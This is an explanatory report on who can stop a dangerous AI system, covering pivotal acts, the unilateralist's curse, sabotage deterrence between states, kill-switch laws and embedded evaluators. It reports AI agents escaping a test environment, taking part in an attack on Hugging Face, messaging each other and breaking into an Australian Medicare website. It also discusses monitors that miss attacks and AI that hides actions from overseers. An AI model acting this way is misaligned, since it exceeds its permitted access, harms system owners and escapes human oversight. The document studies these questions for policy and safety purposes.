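Suppose the AI would kill all 8 billion people now alive and the shutdown would kill 1 billion. For the shutdown to reduce expected deaths, the probability that the threat is real multiplied by the share of the harm the shutdown would prevent must exceed 12.5%. If the shutdown would prevent only a fifth of the harm, the threat must be more than 62.5% likely to be real.

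Suppose also that the other evidence puts the chance of a real attack at 5%, and that the people in charge would be unreachable in half of real attacks but in only 5% of false alarms. Losing contact with them raises the chance to about 34%, which is still too low. If the network shutdown cut them off, their silence is equally likely in a real attack and a false alarm, so the chance stays at 5% and even a shutdown certain to stop the AI would not be justified.

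Someone who also counted future generations would put D far higher and might accept a shutdown on much weaker evidence. But a shutdown that caused civilisation to collapse could prevent those future lives too, so K would also rise.

OpenAI's thirty-minute pause rule is also a default, but it is easier to defend because staff can resume a paused run. Gruetzemacher's footnote, by contrast, mentions electromagnetic pulses and nuclear weapons as possible ways to bring about Class 2 conditions. He doesn't propose using them by default, but a protocol would have to explicitly rule out doing so, since other nuclear powers might retaliate before anyone could explain their use.

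Governments could prepare for a loss of contact in less dangerous ways. They could pass authority to named deputies in different places, each with a separate means of communication, so that losing contact with one official would not remove human judgement from the decision. They could also limit the default response to a measure that is easy to reverse. For example, staff at a power station might have standing orders to disconnect a particular data centre if they lost contact for a day, provided reviewers had checked beforehand that no hospital depended on it.

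## One actor acting for everyone: pivotal acts and sabotage

Welchia's author released the worm without asking anyone, and Vermeer chose his three options partly because the United States might be able to carry them out alone. Some writers on AI risk defend acting alone as a strategy, arguing that one developer or government may have to stop everyone else's dangerous AI and that asking permission would fail.

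The best-known version is the pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety theory, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers were using the term for events that secure a good outcome or make one much more likely. A pivotal act need not be aggressive. In one of the entry's examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed so that they have time to make AI safe. In another, an AI prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, preferably for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. Most of the debate has been about acts like the second example.

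### Yudkowsky's case for acting alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, argued in 2022 that once one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others will soon be able to as well. He roughly estimated five more within two years. Even if all the large developers held back, he argued, smaller ones would eventually catch up, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. On this argument, a careful developer that gains the ability first delays disaster only briefly unless it stops the others. His usual example of an act that would stop them is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI.

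Yudkowsky doubted that consultation could achieve this, partly because some large developers had leaders who openly dismissed talk of AI safety. His other reason, in a passage that the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), was that the people who don't want the problem solved are about as powerful as those who do. He thought milder measures, such as using a language model to improve public debate, would not stop a reckless competitor six months later. He concluded that a sufficient act would need an AI able to do things its developers could not work out for themselves.

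Yudkowsky does not propose burning the chips. He says the example slightly overstates the power a pivotal act would need, and that he chose it to be frank about how frightening any such act would be.

If he is right, a pivotal act would be unusually hard to review. Outsiders would not see the plan, and even the developer might not understand it, since the AI would have worked out the parts that people couldn't. The developer could still refuse to go ahead, but it would have to base that decision on how much it trusted the AI rather than on its own understanding of the plan.

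One act might also not be enough. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post written after OpenAI released GPT-5, asks what would stop people from building new chips after the old ones had burned. Somebody would have to watch the factories indefinitely, which would give them continuing power over everyone else. A company acting without government support could also expect the nearest government to arrest its staff and seize the AI.

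### Critch's reply and the answers to it

Critch had already argued against such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agrees that this kind of AI could cause human extinction, and that a safe first project would not protect the world if unsafe ones continued. But he denies that this justifies the first project shutting down the others by hacking, physical sabotage, media campaigns or threats. Before a company can do that, it will probably have developed other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and they can then help regulate the technology.

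Critch also thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company planning one has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, so other institutions stop trusting it. As it grows, new employees who question the plan look like potential traitors. If the company acquires a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Competitors will probably hear of the plan from people who change jobs. They will then fear an attack and race to acquire the technology first.

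The distrust inside the company would weaken review in particular, because the team would exclude colleagues who doubt the plan, and they are the people most likely to find a mistake in it. Critch's account is a plausible prediction, but he offers no example of this happening, and he said in 2022 that none of the leading developers seemed to hold the pivotal-act view.

He does want humanity to have tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse. But he objects to AI developers planning and building them, because the people with the most reason to use such a tool against competitors should not be the ones who hold it. A reader replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, because people who favour acting alone usually do so after giving up on persuading bodies like the United Nations.

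In his second post, Critch suggested a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example was a more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer.

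An engineer in the same discussion tried to design the monitoring part, with a person reviewing every alert before the system acted, since a false alarm could mean attacking a site in Russia or China. The engineer also pointed out that the system could fail without being hacked, because its detection software could miss a rogue AI. Even if many institutions share the response, they therefore still have to judge whether the danger is real.

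Another commenter on Critch's second post defended pivotal acts by distinguishing between causing less harm oneself and having less harm happen overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator barred some tests. This reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, committees could make a safety project less likely to do damage itself but too slow to prevent damage by others. The commenter also objected to treating the whole idea as shameful, because if a pivotal act did turn out to be necessary, people who had never been able to discuss it would have to improvise one.

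The Knight Capital case supports the last point, since the firm's staff had no emergency plan to debate beforehand. But as Critch describes, competitors can also read an open plan and may be alarmed by it. Planning in secret avoids this but loses outside criticism.

Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about AI. People who expect a sudden jump in its abilities, and near-certain disaster without intervention, are more willing to gamble on one large act. One participant who expected more gradual change gave a planned pivotal act about a 2–5% chance of being the solution. *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a comment on the term, criticizes it for nudging people towards heroic actions, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways.

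### The unilateralist's curse

Acting alone can be dangerous even with good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take a step that would affect them all. If each wants only the common good and acts on their own judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

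When any one actor can act alone, the most favourable estimate determines whether anyone acts. Suppose five companies can each disable a suspicious AI project on the other side of the world. Four think this would do more harm than good, and the fifth thinks it would do slightly more good than harm. Only the fifth company's opinion then counts, and it is the one most likely to be too optimistic. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have overpaid, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

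Let each of the five have a 10% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful act, and let their mistakes be independent. The chance that none of them favours it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is 41%. If three must agree, the chance falls to

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. With twenty companies instead of five, the chance that at least one acts alone is 88%. The curse therefore gets worse as more actors gain the ability to act.

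Review can also block a necessary act. If each of the five has a 90% chance of recognising a necessary act, a majority approves it 99% of the time, but all five approve it only 59% of the time.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a necessary act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 99.999% |
| Two | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| Three | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Four | 0.05% | 92% |
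| Five | 0.001% | 59% |

Letting any one company veto an act is thus as dangerous as letting any one company approve it. When one approval is enough, an over-optimistic company releases the harmful act 41% of the time, and when one veto is enough, an over-cautious company blocks the necessary act equally often.

Requiring a second approval cuts the chance of a harmful act by 33 percentage points and raises the chance of missing a necessary one by only 0.045 points, a ratio of 729 to one. If a harmful act and a missed necessary one would be equally disastrous, acting on one approval is better only if the act was already more than 99.8% likely to be necessary before any of the five judged it. Requiring a third approval is worthwhile unless the expected loss from missing a necessary act is more than nine times the expected loss from a harmful one.

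These figures assume that the reviewers are competent, and Yudkowsky disputes this. If each reviewer recognised a necessary act only 40% of the time, because they were rivals or didn't take the danger seriously, a majority would approve it only 32% of the time, while at least one would act alone 92% of the time. Acting alone therefore looks much better if the act is necessary. Critch's suggestion of showing evidence to outsiders is in effect an attempt to raise the 40%. Neither side has measured that percentage, and the calculation also leaves out the time that consultation takes.

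Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that they concede the historical record does not support it. This is a fair objection to a general rule, since many useful inventions and reforms began with one person whom most others thought mistaken. But people could usually abandon the ones that turned out badly. The case for conformity is much stronger when nobody can undo the act, as with destroying the world's chips.

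The case for requiring several people to agree is weaker when the act is a pause. If any one of five people can pause a training run, the company will get more needless pauses than if three had to agree, but it will hardly ever miss a necessary one. Someone is more likely to act when each person can act alone, which is a reason to require several approvals before destroying something but to let one person stop something that can restart.

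### Reviewers who share the same evidence

The fall from 41% to 0.9% depends on the reviewers making mistakes independently. Five reviewers who read the same alert from the same AI monitor may all make the same mistake. Suppose that in some share of cases all five follow the monitor, which wrongly favours a harmful act 10% of the time, and that in the rest they judge independently as before.

| Share of cases in which all five follow the monitor | Harmful act goes ahead if one may act | Harmful act goes ahead if three must agree |
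|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half | 25% | 5.4% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

The benefit of requiring a majority falls from 40 percentage points to 20, then to zero. Shared evidence makes the curse milder, because there are fewer separate mistakes for somebody to act on. But when all five reviewers follow the monitor, they are in effect one reviewer, and adding five more who also follow it would change nothing.

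A second monitor with independent errors would help much more. If each monitor wrongly favours a harmful act 10% of the time and both must agree, the chance that the act is approved falls from 10% to 1%. But necessary acts would also be approved less often. If each monitor recognises a necessary act 90% of the time, both would approve it only 81% of the time. Independence may be hard to obtain, since two monitors built on similar models or trained on similar data could make the same mistakes. A hostile AI that learned to deceive one of them might deceive both, and its chance of success could be higher than 10%.

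### States that deter each other by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the idea of preventive action to states. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, threatens its rivals because it could either lose control of the AI, endangering everybody, or keep control and dominate them. They expect the rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, and argue that this prospect should deter any state from starting.

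They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear powers from attacking each other. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that it could postpone superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation because states only have to recognise how vulnerable their projects are.

The measures form a ladder:

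- Spies read a developer's messages and break into its employees' devices.
- Covert saboteurs steal the model or quietly spoil its training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks delete code or disable data centres and the power plants that supply them.
- Missiles or other physical attacks destroy the data centres or power plants.
- Wider hostilities threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

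Hendrycks and his co-authors think that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that a state could not reliably protect its project. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

The attacking state would decide for itself. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". An attack would therefore need only one approval, the rule that lets through the most harmful acts. If five states could carry out such an attack, and each had a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, the chance that at least one would attack is again 41%. With only two powers, there is a single rival, so the chance is 10%, but that rival judges repeatedly.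 A 1% chance of a wrong attack each month adds up to about 45% over five years.

The deterrence chapter does not specify who would authorise an attack or how much evidence would be required. Elsewhere, Hendrycks and colleagues write that defining the thresholds for escalation is one of the problems that have no clean technical solution. A head of government would probably decide, advised by the intelligence agencies that had gathered the evidence. The target could not correct a mistake before a covert attack, because a warning might ruin the attack.

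Much of the evidence would come from spying. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Stolen messages might reveal what a company was building, but engineers' boasts and speculation could easily look like a national plan. A data centre that serves ordinary customers may look much like one training a dangerous model. To reduce such mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

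They suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether the facility complied with agreed limits. This would protect company and military secrets, which a human inspector might remember and leak. But officials who receive only a verdict have nothing else to check. Both governments would depend on the same AI, so one mistake could mislead both, as with the five reviewers and their shared monitor.

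The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for covert sabotage. A country that launches a nuclear first strike can expect its own destruction, but one that corrupts a training run may suffer nothing, because training is unpredictable even without interference and the target may blame a software fault. The lower risk of retaliation makes it easier to act on poor evidence. Covert sabotage also conflicts with another part of the proposal, in which every state's readiness to attack is common knowledge and nobody misreads an attack. Sabotage could also make the AI more dangerous if the corrupted data damaged its safety training but left its abilities intact.

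These risks would matter less if the threat of sabotage alone kept states from racing, since nobody would then need to attack. But the threat could also encourage secrecy. A state that feared sabotage might hide its projects or spread them over many sites, and its rivals would then have less evidence of what it was doing and become more suspicious. Critch's prediction about companies that fear each other seems to apply to governments too.

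Hendrycks and colleagues give two earlier cases in which people considered preventive attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to prevent its rise, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, both countries acquired large nuclear arsenals, and no nuclear war has followed. These cases show that informed and serious people can favour an irreversible act that later looks unnecessary, although their fears may have been well founded and the world may have been lucky.

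Hendrycks and colleagues also recall how the Manhattan Project's scientists decided whether to test the first atomic bomb, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. A few people made this decision for everyone, but they at least set a limit first. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to stay near Compton's limit, but they set no similar limit on the risk that an attack on a data centre starts a war.

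The chapter briefly mentions a less unilateral form of sabotage, in which states share "joint off-switches" for AI projects. It does not specify how many states would have to agree to use one. If any state could switch off a project alone, one mistaken government could stop it, though a project that had only been switched off could restart. If every state had to agree, the government running the project could veto the shutdown.

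## Laws and outside reviewers: who can order a stop

In 2026, OpenAI's own staff and executives made the known decisions to stop its agents and decided when to restart them. Several governments have passed or proposed laws on who else may order a stop and who must be told about an incident. Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access, and these evaluators see much more than the public does but apparently can't halt anything.

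The main legal texts are the European Union's AI Act, two U.S. state laws, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed.

| Instrument | Who may order a stop, and who carries it out | Who reviews the decision | Who must be told, and how fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system does both | Usually nobody at the time | National authorities, within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, sooner for the worst | Starts in December 2027 for some systems, August 2028 for others |
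| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission asks, and the developer acts | EU courts | The Commission's AI Office, "without undue delay" | Commission's powers in force since August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security orders, and the developer acts | The Secretary again, then a federal appeals court | The Department of Homeland Security, within 15 days | In committee |
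| California's SB 53 | No emergency stop power | Does not apply | A state emergency office, within 15 days, or an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No emergency stop power | Does not apply | The state, within 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |

### The European stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act comes close to a legal duty to keep a human on the loop. It covers high-risk systems, such as those used to choose staff or help run a power grid. The developer must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, overrule its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must then stop in a safe state. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the training and authority to do it. Assigning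 the job this way would have helped at OpenAI on 20 September, when staff were unsure whether anyone should stop the run.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which picks out people at a distance, for example by their faces on a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Separate checks let fewer wrong matches through. If two officers each accepted 65% of wrong matches, like the students in the automation-bias study, both would accept about 42% of them if they judged independently, but 65% if the second officer simply agreed with the first.

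These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Even without the delay, they would probably not have covered OpenAI's experiments, because testing a model's hacking skills isn't one of the listed uses.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under different rules. This August the EU gained powers to inspect these models, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers, according to a news report on a congressman's website (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026)). The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or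 €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer can still run a withdrawn model internally. If agents escaped from a training run in California, the Commission could do little to end the run quickly.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American bill comes closer to creating an emergency power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

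These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down entirely. The department could also require milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving the services that depend on it to a backup.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any one of four events would count:

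- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

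Only the second event requires harm, so the Secretary could act early. The fourth is much broader than what RAND and others call loss of control, since a customer-service program that pursued the wrong goal for an afternoon might qualify. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The company then has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for the order, and it doesn't specify what the company must show before restarting. By contrast,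 the FBI's warrants for removing PlugX expired after two weeks unless a judge renewed them.

It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, had been released. The department could reply that, under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good argument that the exclusion still applied. Lawmakers could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test.

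The reporting deadline is also too long for the emergency power to depend on it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August. By then, OpenAI had shut down the last version of the research model. The government would have needed to learn of the attack some other way, such as from OpenAI's public statement on 21 July.

The requirement to keep a working shutdown may be more useful than the power to order one. OpenAI's first sweep missed a version of the model, and a company that had to demonstrate a complete shutdown would have a reason to keep a complete list of versions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that no single button exists, because a powerful system runs across many computers. Somebody also has to notice the problem before a shutdown can happen. According to Axios, in ten trials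 of 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitors never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse. The Democrats will then control both houses, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. In September the Senate blocked an attempt to speed up a separate kill-switch bill by the Republican senator John Kennedy, according to Mark's blog post *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026).

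Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block a release would help with dangers found in testing, but it would come too late for dangers that begin before release.

### State deadlines and audits

The state laws leave the decision to stop with the company and require it to report afterwards. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York's RAISE Act will give it 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. An audit could reveal that a company has no written rule on who may stop a run, or that it never rehearses a shutdown, but the auditor would almost certainly not be there during an emergency.

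These state rules may not last. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in incident reporting, audits and risk disclosure. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants to keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rule would. Lieu also opposes using federal standards to limit how strict state rules can be.

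California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can review decisions that no regulator saw at the time, and the state may be able to obtain the on-call messages that METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine.

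### The Medicare portal and the value of a deadline

Reporting rules matter because outsiders can't protect themselves from an incident they haven't heard of. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

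The agent read parts of the site's internal program files and wrote a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company discovered the breach in August, during its review of past activity, but didn't tell anyone in the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't see the message for almost 36 hours and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

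| Stage | Approximate length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the breach | 54 days | Better monitoring |
| OpenAI knew, but the government did not | 30 days | A legal deadline |
| The news travelled through the government | 9 days | A named contact who answers at any hour |

If OpenAI had met a 72-hour reporting deadline, the total would have fallen from 93 days to 66. Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part. It could even give companies less reason to look. Still, the 30 days between discovery and report were the easiest part to avoid. With earlier notice, Services Australia could have closed the hole in the website, which was presumably open to anyone else who found it, or taken the site offline.

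None of the American rules would clearly have helped. SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their own developers, so reading files on a statistics server probably wouldn't count. The Kill Switch Act might not cover the breach because it was part of a test. Under all of the American rules, the report would go to an American authority, and no one would have to tell the Australian agency whose server it was. A more useful rule would require the company to warn the owner of the affected system directly, wherever that owner is.

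At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is an understandable reason to wait a few days, since a wrong warning wastes the recipient's time and may name the wrong culprit, but a poor reason to wait a month. Kwon said OpenAI had learned to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

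*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. The number of reports may become a problem, because OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. A short first warning followed by a fuller account would probably work better than one complete report, if the warning reaches somebody who can act on it.

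### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of outside check on 12 September 2026 and committed his company to it. Embedded evaluators from independent organisations would work inside an AI developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The evaluators could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

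The main argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which began as a non-profit, is now one of the evaluators and so has an interest in this conclusion. But the dates support it, since the agents were leaving each other messages in May, while the model was still in training.

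On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump that supports internal and external audits. The accord, which AP describes as voluntary, gives the government no way to stop a system, and a company could in principle abandon its audits at any time.

Payment was an early difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and agreed to pay it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies already had a joint business group. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which states that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine.

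Early in October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Both feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable, but to explain why a model is dangerous, an evaluator may need the details of how the company trained it.

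Under Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require it to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

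OpenAI announced four evaluators a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments differ:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR is examining the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and plans a second study of its monitors.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
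- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Many researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

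The missing messages matter especially for emergency responses. An evaluator who could read them might have learned in May that one team had seen agents on the internet, and in June why the on-call staff let a run continue. Neither would show up in test results or model weights. Employees could tell Apollo about such things in conversation, but Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a useful concession that allows Apollo to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

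Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to talk.

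Nothing that the companies or evaluators have announced appears to let an evaluator halt a run. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop, while METR can only persuade Anthropic or publish. Apollo Research itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations may be of little value if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

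Giving evaluators their own off switch would have drawbacks, because they would not bear the losses from a needless pause, and a company that feared one might show them less. They could instead have the right to page the people who can stop a run, and to go to the board if nobody answers. If the Kill Switch Act passed, they could also warn the Department of Homeland Security, which would have the power to order a stop but might not know about the danger. The bill doesn't mention evaluators, and their confidentiality agreements might prevent such a warning, so lawmakers would need to explicitly protect evaluators who give one.

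### Oversight that reassures without protecting

Requiring human oversight can make things worse, according to the legal and policy scholar Ben Green. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of software used in government decisions. He found that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they follow the software's bad advice, override its good advice, or both. The policies then legitimise flawed software, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That person also takes the blame when the tool goes wrong.

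Article 14 is open to this criticism. It requires developers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but someone can know about a bias and still have it. A company could install a stop button, train its staff and satisfy an inspector without finding out how often the staff press the button when they should. Green's argument also applies to embedded evaluators, since a company may cite their presence as proof of safety while keeping them away from its worst problems.

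Supporters of oversight can reply that removing the requirement would leave flawed systems in use with nobody obliged to stop them. Many of the decisions Green studied were also harder than deciding to stop a machine. An official who uses a risk score in a bail decision has to predict what one person will do, and either granting or denying bail can do serious harm. A pause needs only a reasonable doubt and is easy to undo, so oversight should work better there, although the delay on 20 September shows that it can still fail.

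Green would also keep people involved. He proposes that an agency first justify using the software at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the plan. An AI company could gather such evidence by planting test alarms, and a regulator could require the company to publish how many its staff missed and how long they took to respond to the rest.

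### Abuse of a power to stop

A government that can shut down an AI system may do so for the wrong reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the AI Kill Switch Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a real emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He doubts that officials could use it quickly enough against a cyberattack. He also fears that it would set a false baseline of safety, with companies doing what the law requires and then no longer competing to be safer.

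The broad definition of loss of control makes abuse easier to imagine. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company for criticising the president could find a time when its model had pursued an unintended goal. The two officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president. A company could lose its customers if its product were unavailable for even a few weeks, and disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

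Outsiders such as a hostile state could also exploit this power by provoking a widely used model into hiding its actions from a monitor, then waiting for the department to shut the model down. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the section on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement.

Defenders can point to several limits. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get no direct access to a developer's servers, so an official couldn't shut a model down secretly or by mistake. The company would receive the order, and could see what it would disrupt and object before a large shutdown was complete. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress. A court can usually suspend an agency's order while it hears a challenge, and nothing in the bill forbids that. An order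 could still matter when a company knows about a danger and refuses to act, or disagrees with the government about how serious it is, though Thierer's concern about speed is fair.

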